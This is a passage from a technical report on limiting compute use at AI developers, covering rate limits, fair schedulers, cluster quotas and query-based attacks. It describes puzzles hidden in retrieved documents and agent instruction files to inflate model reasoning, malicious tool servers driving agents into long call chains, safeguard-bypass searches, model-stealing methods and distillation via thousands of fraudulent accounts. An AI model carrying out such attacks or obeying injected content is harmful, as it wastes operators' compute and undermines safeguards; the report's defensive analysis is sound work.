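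Liu and colleagues then simulated a service in which 10% of the traffic was hostile. The hostile requests took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the throughput for everyone else. If the 10% refers to requests, each hostile one took about 16 times as much computing time as a normal one. The service capped answers at about 32,000 tokens, but this helped little because the average hostile answer was well below the cap. Lowering the cap to 10,000 would stop more of the attack but also cut off legitimate work on hard problems.

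A per-user token limit is more effective here because the extra computation counts against the attacker's own allowance. With a limit of 80,000 output tokens a minute, an attacker could get about four of these long answers each minute, while an ordinary user could get about 28 answers of normal length.

This defence fails if someone other than the user supplies the text that increases token use. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid puzzles in web pages and other documents that a model reads to answer a question. They told the model to solve the puzzle and use the result for some trivial detail, such as inserting the word "true". The user still got a correct answer and had little reason to suspect anything. For a question about the first human on Mars, reasoning grew from 384 tokens to 10,624. On one set of questions, the increase was 46-fold.

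A problem's difficulty for people was a poor guide to how many tokens the models used. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on Sudoku puzzles and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that puzzles with many small, checkable steps lead a model to keep backtracking.

A researcher's coding agent could read a poisoned file in the same way. When Kumar and colleagues hid puzzles in instruction files for coding agents, token use rose by up to 12.7 times. A per-user limit would then block the researcher, who is the victim, but it would protect the researcher's colleagues.

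Not all of the attacks transfer well. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison on OpenAI's o1 model, the ReasoningBomb method increased reasoning by at most about 20%, while their own method increased it more than 14-fold. All of these experiments used finished models, so the figures are only a rough guide to how a model still in training would respond.

### Budgets for teams and agents

A developer can apply the same limiter at several levels. For example, each member of a ten-person team might have 200,000 tokens a minute, the team 1 million, and all users together 5 million. The limiter accepts a request only if every level has enough tokens left, and it must reserve tokens at all three levels or none. The team limit is lower than the sum of its members' limits because the members rarely all work at full speed at the same time. OWASP recommends an overall limit to counter attacks that use several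 accounts, but that limit is not enough by itself because one busy user could exhaust it for everyone.

AI agents can undermine per-user limits by starting more agents. Agent libOS prevents this by counting each call against the agent that makes it and every process above it in the chain, so an agent that starts forty others gets no additional allowance. Before each call takes place, the limiter must have the same parent links that investigators use to trace usage.

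Agents also need a budget for the whole task. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes how research on resource attacks moved from single model calls to agents, where every step can look normal while the total becomes excessive. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a malicious tool server, a program that offers functions for agents to call. The server changed only descriptions and replies, but this led agents to make long chains of unnecessary calls before they received the correct result. In tests with six language models, tasks ran to more than 60,000 tokens and the cost per query rose by up to 658 times. A cap on the length of each answer does not stop this, because the agent can keep making more calls.

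A cap on steps does stop it. Such caps save so much because, even in normal tasks, an agent usually sends its whole history to the model again at each step. If the history grows by 2,000 tokens per step, the model reads 930,000 tokens over 30 steps and 3.66 million over 60. Doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the input, although saved results reduce the cost of rereading the history.

Agyemang and colleagues give each agent a token budget from a common pool. Their program issues a warning at 85% of the budget. At 100%, it saves the agent's state to disk and stops the agent. A session can use 50,000 to 500,000 tokens over dozens of calls, and stopping without saving the state would waste all that work. Agent libOS also counts tool calls, bytes read and written, and processor time. OWASP recommends tighter caps for agents that process untrusted content, which fits the evidence from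 Kumar and Zhou. It also recommends ending an agent's run cleanly and raising an alert when the agent breaches a hard limit.

### Refusals and retries

When a limiter refuses a request, the user's software normally receives the web error code 429, "Too Many Requests". A Retry-After header can specify how long to wait. The software should distinguish a temporary limit from an exhausted monthly quota, because retrying after a few seconds only helps with the first. Evaluation software also needs to recognise refused requests, or it may count them as wrong answers.

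Badly timed retries can keep a service overloaded. If 100 programs receive a refusal at the same moment and all wait exactly one second, they collide again one second later. Agyemang and colleagues use growing, randomised delays instead. Before retry *k*, counting from zero, their program waits

delay = min(maximum delay, base × 2^*k* + random number between 0 and base)

With a base of one second, the delays are 1 to 2 seconds, then 2 to 3, 4 to 5 and 8 to 9, up to the maximum. The growing delays reduce the load while the problem lasts, and the random part spreads out the programs' return. The random part never exceeds one second, however, so 100 programs would still arrive within a second of one another. Letting it grow with the delay would spread them better. If a Retry-After header is present, it replaces the calculated delay, so a service that sends every program the same value could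 bring them all back at once. Cunningham saw waiting times spike when capacity returned after a simulated outage and the retrying programs arrived together.

Agyemang and colleagues became interested in the problem after running 11 coding agents on one Anthropic key. Three agents failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers believe all 11 would have finished if the agents had started five seconds apart. In later tests with simulated agents and a simulated model service, 72% to 100% of agents failed when ten or more ran without coordination, compared with 0% to 18% when the researchers' program coordinated them.

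The comparison overstates the program's benefit, because the simulated agents gave up at the first error they could not recover from, while a well-written agent would retry by itself. In a further test that supports this reading, Agyemang and colleagues kept the cap on simultaneous requests but switched off the other functions, and 81.8% of agents still failed. Automatic retries contributed more than any other function.

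### Sharing an overloaded model fairly

Rate limits can leave expensive chips idle. If only one researcher is working at midnight, a limit of five requests a minute still applies, although nobody else needs the capacity. Fair scheduling avoids this waste by ordering users' requests instead of refusing those above a fixed number.

Sheng and colleagues presented the Virtual Token Counter (VTC) at OSDI, a computer systems conference, in 2024. It keeps a counter of the service that each user has received:

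1. When the model has room for another request, the scheduler takes the oldest request from the waiting user with the lowest counter.
2. It immediately adds the cost of the input tokens to that user's counter.
3. It adds the cost of each output token as the model produces it, so there is no need to know the output length in advance.
4. When a user returns after having no requests in the queue, it raises the user's counter to at least the lowest counter among the users already waiting.

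Without the last step, a user returning after a week away would have a very low counter and could monopolise the model until the counter caught up.

Sheng and colleagues proved that, while two users both have requests waiting, the difference in the service they receive never exceeds

2 × max(input weight × longest input, output weight × tokens that fit in memory)

In the main experiment, an input token had a weight of 1, an output token had a weight of 2, and the memory held 10,000 tokens. The difference could therefore never exceed 40,000 units, equivalent to 20,000 output tokens, however long the two users competed. No scheduler that keeps the chips busy and never interrupts a running request can guarantee a maximum difference of less than half that.

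They tested VTC on ten minutes of traffic based on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models. The traffic came from 27 simulated users, who together sent 210 requests a minute to a small model on one chip. A lower service gap in the results means a more equal distribution:

| Method | Average service gap | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 434 | 777 |
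| Limit of 5 requests a minute | 84 | 340 |
| Limit of 30 requests a minute | 309 | 747 |
| VTC | 252 | 779 |

The strict limit produced the most equal service but less than half the throughput. The looser limit was less fair and slower than VTC. Predicting output lengths reduced VTC's gap only slightly, to 240, and perfect predictions would have reduced it only to 228.

However, VTC leaves a serious security gap because it does not refuse requests that fit in memory. Someone with a stolen account could use the model's entire capacity when demand is low. VTC also gives each account a separate share, so anyone who controls several accounts gets several shares. A developer therefore still needs quotas and rate limits alongside a fair scheduler.

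Equal shares may also be the wrong goal when a release decision depends on one team's tests. VTC can use weights to give some users a larger share. Cunningham divides users into classes, some with guaranteed capacity and some that get only what is left over. In one experiment, demand rose to 22 simultaneous requests on a small server with room for 16. The system refused low-priority requests, and 99% of the guaranteed ones began to receive an answer within 1.2 seconds. When the server accepted every request, the comparable time rose above 19 seconds. That baseline had no rate limits, so the experiment does not show how much better the classes are than ordinary rate limits.

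Later work also questions whether token counts measure service properly. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) criticises VTC for ignoring the computation saved when requests begin with the same text. *Equinox* (2025) argues that a fair scheduler should also consider waiting times and chip utilisation. For agents, *Justitia* (2025) focuses on when a whole task finishes. It lets agents use as much capacity as they need, one after another, in the order they would have finished under equal sharing.

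Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, developed this concern with whole tasks into a system called Duru. It measures how much sharing has slowed an agent down, compared with having the model to itself:

slowdown = (running time + waiting time) ÷ time needed alone

Time spent on tools does not count. Duru then adjusts for how busy the system is. If four agents share one model equally, a task that takes 10 minutes alone should take 40. Duru scores it 1 if it does and 2 if it takes 80 minutes, which means the agent got half its fair share. The scheduler serves the agents with the highest scores first and can admit an agent that has waited too long even when memory is nearly full. Duru uses earlier measurements to estimate how long a task would take alone, and these estimates were off by less than 2% on average.

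Lee and colleagues tested Duru with three models and three sets of recorded agent traffic. Only the worst-treated 1% of agents have scores above the 99th percentile. Duru reduced that percentile by 44.4% on average compared with leading systems, and by up to 79.5%. Its throughput ranged from 91.8% to 127.4% of theirs, so greater fairness came with slightly lower throughput in some cases and higher throughput in others.

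The same study shows that scheduling for efficiency can harm individual users. One existing scheduler keeps an agent's saved results in memory while the agent waits for a tool. On one set of traffic, this raised throughput to 3.5 times that of first come, first served, but the 99th-percentile score rose from 3.5 to 25.5 as more agents ran at once. A version of VTC had a different problem because it switched between agents to equalise their token counts. This pushed their saved results out of memory, so the model had to process the same text again.

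## Sharing compute on development clusters

Request and token limits affect only work that goes through a model service. Researchers also train models, run evaluations and debug code directly on a cluster, a group of connected servers that often hold eight AI chips each. A job keeps its chips until it ends, even if it isn't using them. To limit this use, a developer needs rules in the scheduler that assigns the chips.

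### How a job gets chips and loses them

*Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that the Chinese technology company ZTE runs on several AI clusters. Each team has its own queue. Before a job starts, its team must have enough unused quota for the type of chip it needs, and enough of those chips must be free. A training job that runs on many servers starts only when all its chips are available, a rule engineers call gang scheduling. Without this rule, a job that needs 128 chips could occupy 64 of them for hours while it waits for the rest.

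Suppose a team with a quota of 256 chips is using 160 and submits a job that needs 128 more, for a total of 288. Under a hard quota, the job waits even if 500 chips are idle. If the scheduler allows borrowing, the team can take the missing 32 chips from another team's unused quota. The lending team can get them back through preemption, in which the scheduler stops a running job and gives its chips to another. Kant preempts gang-scheduled jobs as a whole, so reclaiming those 32 chips would stop the job on all 128.

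Kant also preempts jobs to make room for others with higher priority, and to help a large job that has waited too long. Suppose the first job in the queue needs 512 chips and only 300 are free. Strict arrival order would leave the 300 idle. Letting smaller jobs go ahead would use those chips, but a steady supply of small jobs could keep the large one waiting indefinitely. Kant uses a form of backfill that lets the small jobs run but stops them once the large job's wait passes a threshold. Other versions of backfill avoid most of these preemptions by using each job's requested running time to pick small jobs that should finish before the large one can start.

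*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes the scheduling rules for two research clusters at Meta. Each project had a cap on the number of chips it could use. A job could not be preempted during its first two hours, so even low-priority work could make some progress, and the scheduler ended any job still running after seven days. If a server failed a health check, the scheduler put the affected job back in the queue.

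A job that stops early loses the work done since its last checkpoint. Large jobs on Meta's clusters typically saved a checkpoint every hour, so an interrupted job lost half an hour of work on average. For a job on 1,024 GPUs, that is 512 GPU-hours, plus the time to restart.

### Fair share and dominant resource fairness

A quota sets a ceiling, whereas a fair-share rule moves a group up or down the queue according to its recent use. Slurm, a scheduler that Meta and many universities use, has a classic version of this rule:

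F = 2^(−*U*/*S*)

*S* is the share of the cluster a group is entitled to, and *U* is its share of recent use. A group entitled to 25% that used 50% gets 2^(−2) = 0.25. It would get 0.5 if it had used exactly 25%, and 1 if it had used nothing. *Classic Fairshare Algorithm*, from SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm, explains that old use gradually stops counting. The scheduler multiplies past use by a decay factor for each period that has passed. With a factor of 0.5 per week, 8,000 GPU-hours from three weeks ago count as 1,000.

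The fair-share result is one term in a weighted sum. SchedMD's *Priority and Fair Trees* (2019) lists other terms, including waiting time, job size, the part of the cluster and the job's service class. Suppose a developer gives fair share a weight of 10,000 and waiting time a weight of 3,000, and sets the other weights to zero. A new job from a group exactly at its entitlement scores 5,000. A job from the group that used twice its share starts at 2,500 and gains up to 3,000 as it waits. If waiting time counts in full after seven days, that job must wait almost six days before it outranks a newly submitted job from the other group.

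The job with the highest priority score does not always go first. According to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, Slurm first considers jobs that can preempt others and jobs with advance reservations. SchedMD also notes that Fair Tree replaced the classic fair-share formula as the default in version 19.05. Fair Tree compares whole accounts before it compares the users within them.

Fair share does not cap anything. If nobody else is waiting, a group with a factor of 0.01 can still take every free chip.

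Both quotas and fair share become harder to apply when jobs need different mixes of resources. Dominant resource fairness looks at the resource of which each team uses the largest fraction, and tries to equalise those fractions. Take nine servers with 72 chips and 7,200 GB of memory in total. Each job of a training team needs 4 chips and 100 GB, or 5.6% of the chips and 1.4% of the memory, so chips are its dominant resource. Each job of a data team needs 1 chip and 200 GB, or 1.4% of the chips and 2.8% of the memory, so memory is its dominant resource. The scheduler keeps giving the next job to the team with the lower dominant share until something runs out:

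| Rule | Training team | Data team | Idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each resource for each team | 9 jobs | 18 jobs | 18 |
| Dominant resource fairness | 12 jobs | 24 jobs | 0 |

Under the second rule, the training team holds 48 of the 72 chips and the data team holds 4,800 of the 7,200 GB, two thirds in both cases. Each team runs a third more jobs than it would with an equal split. The gain disappears if chips are every team's scarcest resource, because the rule then divides the chips equally. Chips may commonly be the scarcest resource in language model development. Jobs used less than half of the servers' ordinary memory on the clusters that *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) examines.

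### What runs on development clusters

That study is one of the few public records of a cluster that a developer used only to build language models. It covers 1.09 million jobs on 4,704 chips in two clusters, Seren and Kalos, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory from March to August 2023. On Kalos, evaluations made up 92.9% of the jobs that used AI chips but took only 0.8% of the chip time. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data, made up 3.2% of those jobs and took 94.0% of the chip time. On Seren, which also ran fine-tuning and work on models that handle images, pretraining took 69.5% of the chip time. Users requested anywhere from a few chips to a great many for debugging jobs. The median job on either cluster lasted two minutes.

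Kokolis and colleagues' data on Meta are nearly as old but cover far more. They include 4 million jobs and over 150 million GPU-hours in 11 months, on about 24,000 chips. The workloads included vision research as well as language models. More than 40% of training jobs on the larger cluster used a single chip, for development or evaluation.

Two newer sources help to check whether the pattern has lasted. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 chips during a project to adapt existing language models for medicine, with jobs run between December 2024 and March 2025. The project had the cluster to itself, so the data show what the work needed without competition from other teams. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a week of AI work on a university cluster with 219 chips, where 12 groups had fixed monthly quotas.

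| Cluster | Small or short jobs | Share of jobs | Share of chip time | Large or long jobs | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos | Evaluations | 92.9% | 0.8% | Pretraining | 94.0% |
| Meta, larger cluster | Under 8 chips | Over 90% | Under 10% | 256 chips or more | Over 66% |
| SAKURAONE | One server | 76.9% | 1.8% | 17 servers or more | 73.3% |
| University | Median under 30 minutes | 62% | 11% | Over 4 hours | 73% |

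The imbalance appears on every cluster, despite the different definitions, but the kind of large job may be changing. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a language model project that trained on artificial text and used 16,044 GPU-hours. Generating text took 67% of that time, training 31% and evaluation 0.4%. This is one small project, but it shows that a developer's heaviest use of a cluster may now be running models rather than training them.

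None of these records comes from the current clusters of a company with the most capable models. University data need particular caution because academic clusters have a broader mix of short jobs, debugging and interactive work than many industrial ones, as *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) points out. Most of the data also predate the recent growth in AI agents that run experiments, and these agents could submit many more small jobs than people do.

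### Failures, cancellations and idle chips

Many jobs fail, usually before using much chip time. In Shanghai, about 40% of jobs failed but used only 10% of the chip time, because mistakes in scripts and settings tended to stop a job early. On SAKURAONE, 16.9% of jobs failed and used 0.3% of the chip time.

Hardware faults are rarer but disrupt more work, since one broken chip can stop a job running on a thousand chips. On Meta's larger cluster, they affected 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of running time. Jobs with 1,024 chips ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures.

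Jobs that users cancelled took over 60% of the chip time in the Shanghai trace and 73.5% in the SAKURAONE trace. Konishi and colleagues explain that researchers often set a generous maximum length for a training run, watch the results, and end it when the model stops improving. A cancelled run may therefore have produced what its owner wanted. Some hardware faults also ended in a manual cancellation, so the 0.3% for failed jobs is probably too low.

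Idle capacity is harder to compare because the studies measure different things. Kokolis and colleagues report average utilisation of 83% and 85%, which probably means the share of chips assigned to jobs. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, measured how much of the chips' computing capacity the jobs used. The average was 29% across 7,399 jobs on 319 chips at Princeton University over ten days in autumn 2024. Yet the median wait was nearly two hours for a job that needed one chip and two days for a job that needed several. The main users were chemists and chemical engineers, so the waits are weak evidence about AI developers, but both groups face the same measurement problem. Nvidia's standard tool can show a chip as fully busy when a job uses only one of its 108 processing units. In Shanghai, median utilisation was 97% to 99% by the usual measure and about 40%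 by a stricter one.

A job can also hold chips without ever starting. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) analysed 40.1 million records of training and customer-facing jobs at Alibaba. In 52.7% of them, the scheduler had placed the job on a suitable server but the job never became ready to compute. This is a share of records, so it does not measure how much chip time was wasted. These jobs still count towards a quota for as long as they hold their chips.

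### Whether quotas suit the work

At the laboratory in Shanghai, evaluations waited longer than any other type of job, although they typically needed fewer than four chips. The laboratory had reserved most of its chips for pretraining and gave evaluations low priority on the rest. The reservation probably doesn't explain the whole delay, because researchers also submitted evaluations in large batches, with about 60 test sets per checkpoint, and the last ones in a batch would have waited in any small pool.

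Protecting evaluations would have required few chips. They used 0.8% of the chip time on Kalos, which corresponds to at most 19 of its 2,416 chips on average. A separate pool of 96 chips would have been five times that and only 4% of the cluster. The laboratory shortened the evaluations instead. In one coding test, the chip was idle for 29.5% of the time while the model loaded and the data was prepared, and for another 19.0% while ordinary processors checked the answers. A new program loaded the model once per server and released the chips before the checking began. With it, a collection of 63 test sets finished 1.3 times as fast on one server and 1.8 times as fast on four.

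Preemption could also start an evaluation sooner, but it makes more sense to stop a small job that can restart easily than a large one. Stopping a training job on 1,024 chips would waste about 512 GPU-hours to make room for an evaluation that might need four. Meta usually gave higher priority to large jobs, which displaced small ones when they started.

The clearest evidence that strict quotas leave chips idle comes from Wang and colleagues' university cluster. Groups used up their quotas in bursts during the day, and their chips were then mostly idle until the next burst. Average utilisation was 19.8%, yet short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes, longer than most of them ran. Quotas were only partly to blame, because the scheduler also took jobs in order of arrival and could not distinguish short ones from long ones. The quotas changed monthly, although the groups' needs changed hourly.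 This mismatch is likely to be common, though one week at one university is thin evidence. SAKURAONE had a slower version of the same problem. Its project moved from runs on 17 to 32 servers in January towards runs on 3 to 16 servers from mid-February, so a quota that fitted the first phase would have been too large for the second.

Reserving chips for interactive work has a similar drawback. *NotebookOS* (2025) includes mid-2021 data from Adobe on notebooks, which are documents where researchers run code one piece at a time. The reserved chips were idle more than 81% of the time because people spend much of a session reading and thinking.

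Wang and colleagues' remedy was to let groups borrow. Users label each job as guaranteed, which counts against the quota, or best-effort, which runs on spare chips and may have to stop. The scheduler then calculates how well it is serving each group:

assurance = chips that guaranteed jobs hold ÷ the smaller of the quota and the chips those jobs need

Suppose two groups each have a quota of 40 chips. The first needs 60 and holds 20, so its score is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. The second needs 10 and holds 8, so its score is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. The first group goes next because its score is lower. Claiming to need 600 chips would not lower its score further, because the score is already based on its quota. The scheduler uses predicted running times only to choose between jobs from groups with similar scores, which helps short jobs without putting them ahead of a group with a much lower score.

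In simulations with 27,059 recorded jobs, the system cut the average wait by 46% and raised utilisation by 29.5% compared with the best existing method of its type. Part of the gain came from running two jobs on the same chip. In a test on 16 real chips, the system met its service targets for guaranteed work 93% of the time, so borrowing sometimes interfered with the owners' guarantees. A large developer would have to manage far more chips than this.

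Large jobs need to be able to stop and resume after hardware failures anyway, which makes running-time limits less disruptive for them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites a report by Meta of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours during training on 16,000 chips. On SAKURAONE, 13.6% of jobs with 17 to 32 servers ran for more than a week and would have had to stop and resume under Meta's seven-day rule.

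Limits that users set for themselves work less well. At Princeton, 34.2% of jobs reached the time limit their owners had requested. Some owners intended this, but others lost unfinished work. Only about a fifth of the requested limits were within a factor of two of the actual running time, and such poor estimates make it harder for a scheduler to fit small jobs around large ones.

### What quotas limit after a break-in or a fault

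A quota limits how much GPU time an intruder can use before someone notices. If an intruder takes over an account with a 64-GPU quota on Friday evening and the developer finds out 60 hours later, the loss is at most 3,840 GPU-hours. Without a quota, the intruder could in theory use all 2,416 GPUs of a cluster like Kalos over the same period, a loss of 144,960 GPU-hours.

Borrowing weakens this limit. By default, Wang and colleagues' system lets a group run best-effort jobs on up to twice as many chips as its quota, in addition to its guaranteed jobs. The thief could hold 192 chips and use 11,520 GPU-hours over the weekend. Preemption would return chips to colleagues who need them, but few people may ask for them on a Sunday. A separate monthly cap of 5,000 GPU-hours that includes borrowed chips would stop the thief sooner.

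The limit is also weakest for the accounts that need the most chips. Pretraining took 94% of the chip time on Kalos, so a quota large enough for this work would have done little to contain an intruder in the pretraining team's service account. Developers could require a second person to approve unusually large jobs from such accounts, or raise the accounts' quotas only during planned runs.

For faulty jobs, a maximum running time is often more useful. At Princeton, jobs that ran for more than eight hours and never used their GPUs took up 2.15% of the reserved GPU time. A seven-day limit would cap the waste from an idle job on eight GPUs at 1,344 GPU-hours. The limit does not stop someone stealing compute, because they can submit the job again.

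Chip quotas don't limit the disruption a job causes by restarting. On one of Meta's clusters, a job on 1,024 chips failed and went back into the queue 35 times. Because it had high priority, its restarts preempted other jobs 548 times, involving more than 7,000 chips. The job could have stayed within its project's quota throughout. For the same reason, a stolen account with high priority can do more harm than one would expect from its quota. A cap on automatic restarts would have limited the disruption on Meta's cluster.

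A job within its quota may still be illegitimate. The scheduler checks which account submitted the job and how many chips it requests, but not what the job is for, so cryptocurrency mining on 8 chips looks like any other 8-chip job. Serious misuse may also need very little compute. All the fine-tuning in *It's All Training* took 195 GPU-hours, about a day on one server, so an insider who wanted to train the safeguards out of an unreleased model might never come near a limit. Job labels offer little protection, because an intruder can call any job "evaluation". The Shanghai researchers relied partly on the names users gave their jobs when sorting them into types.

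## Slowing attacks that need many queries

Query-based attacks work by sending a model many inputs and studying the outputs. Someone who uses such an attack to copy a model, for example, may stay far below any quota on chip time. A request limit slows these attacks, and a developer can estimate in advance by how much.

### Estimating the delay

Suppose an attack needs *N* queries, and the attacker has *k* accounts that may each send *r* queries per unit of time. The attack then takes at least

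*T* = *N* / (*kr*)

OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries against a limit of one a minute. With a single account, the attack takes about 167 hours, or seven days. OWASP suggests that this delay may reduce the risk to an acceptable level, especially if the operator is also looking for attacks. With 20 accounts, the attack takes only about 8.3 hours. A developer that reviews its usage logs every Monday would probably catch the week-long attack in progress but miss the faster one.

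If the cap is on total queries, waiting doesn't help the attacker until the quota renews. If each account may send *Q* queries in all, an attacker with *k* accounts can complete an attack that needs *N* queries only if *kQ* is at least *N*. At 400 queries per account, an attack that needs 10,000 queries requires 25 accounts. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends limiting both the number of queries and their rate (entry AML.M0004).

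Treating *N* as a fixed number is a simplification, since many attacks depend on luck. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An attack that works once in a thousand attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. A quota of 100 attempts would therefore still let about one attacker in ten succeed.

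### How many queries each attack needs

In this table, the last three rows follow OWASP's rough estimates, and the first two draw on attacks that researchers or companies have documented.

| Attack | Queries | Time for one account at one query a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model's behaviour | 100,000 or more in known campaigns | 69 days or more |
| Recovering a model's parameters | Hundreds to thousands for simple models, millions for one layer of a language model | Hours to days, or years |
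| Extracting training data | Dozens to hundreds | Less than a day |
| Testing whether a record was in the training data | One or more per record | Minutes per record |
| Searching for inputs that defeat a safeguard | Thousands, or about a tenth as many with full knowledge of the model | Days, or hours |

An attacker can copy a model's behaviour by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. Developers also use distillation legitimately, to pass skills from a large model to a smaller, cheaper one. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, therefore distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. According to OWASP, an attacker needs more queries when the copy has to handle a wider variety of inputs, so copying one narrow skill takes far fewer queries than copying a general assistant.

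It is uncertain how many queries an attacker needs to make a useful copy of a model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits of distillation are very uneven, and are large where a laboratory lacks a full training pipeline for a skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions in-house research in which distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than real attackers had collected, but does not give the number. The Hacker News reported that Google disrupted attempts to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models that involved more than 100,000 prompts.

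A limit on output tokens can slow this attack more than a limit on requests. Anthropic allows its lowest tier of paying customers 50 requests a minute, so one account can send 100,000 prompts in 33 hours. But if the answers average 2,000 tokens, the attacker needs 200 million output tokens, which take 17 days to collect at 8,000 a minute, the lowest output limit in that tier.

### Recovering parameters, then and now

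*Let Them Steal* (2026) credits Tramèr and colleagues with formalising attacks that copy a model through its interface in 2016. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, they attacked simple models that customers had trained on services run by Amazon and BigML, and needed between 650 and 4,013 queries per model.

The attack was cheap because the services returned precise probabilities. A logistic regression, one of the model types they attacked, multiplies each of *d* input numbers by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and turns the result into a probability *p*. The attacker can reverse the last step:

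log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₑ*x*ₑ + *b*, where *e* = *d*

Each query gives one linear equation, and a model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknown parameters, so 101 well-chosen queries are enough to calculate every parameter of a model with 100 inputs. If the service returns only "yes" or "no", the attacker has to search for the inputs at which the answer changes, which takes many more queries.

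Language models have far too many parameters for an attacker to recover them all through queries, but in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

The final layer multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. If *h* is 1,024 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each answer comes with 50,000 scores that can vary in only 1,024 independent ways. An attacker who collects slightly more than 1,024 full sets of scores can use this pattern to determine *h* and calculate the matrix up to an unknown change of coordinates.

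Customers received probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but they could raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could recover a full set of scores by raising the scores of different tokens in turn. If each request reveals four new scores, one set takes 12,500 requests and 1,025 sets take about 12.8 million. At 50 requests a minute, one account would need 178 days. An attacker who could read full sets directly would need 1,025 requests, which would take about 20 minutes at the same rate.

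OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. The attack never produced a working copy of a model, and recent campaigns against public services have tried to copy models' behaviour rather than their parameters.

### Training data and safeguards

Models memorise some of the text they learn from. An attacker can try to extract this text by prompting the model repeatedly and looking for passages that seem too specific to be invented. OWASP says attacks on sensitive training data take dozens to hundreds of crafted inputs, and notes that attackers can often use standard inputs that worked elsewhere. A limit of one query a minute delays such an attack by less than a day.

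Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so the attacker compares the probability of the record with that of similar text. If the interface returns probabilities, one query may be enough to test a patient's medical note. Checking a list of 50,000 people takes at least 50,000 queries, so a rate limit protects the group much better than it protects any one person.

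Searching for inputs that defeat a safeguard is mostly trial and error. The attacker tries a variation and uses the model's response to choose the next one. OWASP estimates that an attacker with no knowledge of the model needs thousands of queries, and one with full knowledge needs roughly a tenth as many.

Anthropic has described one such search against its public service, in which an unnamed laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. At 50 requests a minute, one account could have finished the search in about four hours. A developer would have had to notice the search first to stop the campaign that followed.

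### The distillation campaigns of February 2026

The best evidence on how attackers handle limits comes from public services, where anyone with a payment card can try to open an account. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. Together they had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

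| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replacements for politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents that use tools or operate computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

This comes to roughly 670 exchanges per account. At 50 requests a minute, an account could finish its share in under 14 minutes, while a single account would have needed 222 days for all 16 million. The number of exchanges probably varied widely between accounts, but the average shows why an ordinary per-minute limit was no obstacle.

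Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies went through proxy services, which resell access and spread the traffic across the interfaces of Anthropic and cloud companies. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

Anthropic could recognize the campaigns only by looking at many prompts together. In one example, the prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any customer might do. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

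Anthropic used slightly different evidence to link each campaign to a company. DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers through data attached to the requests. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to recognise as a group, but details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used technical traces and checked the timing against the company's published product plans. Anthropic detected this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

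Anthropic made these attributions itself, in some cases with help from industry partners, and it competes with the companies it accuses. In June, after Anthropic also accused the Chinese technology group Alibaba, Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common in the industry, but his quoted remarks do not cover the fraudulent accounts. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, later made the same general accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

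### Staying under the limit with many accounts

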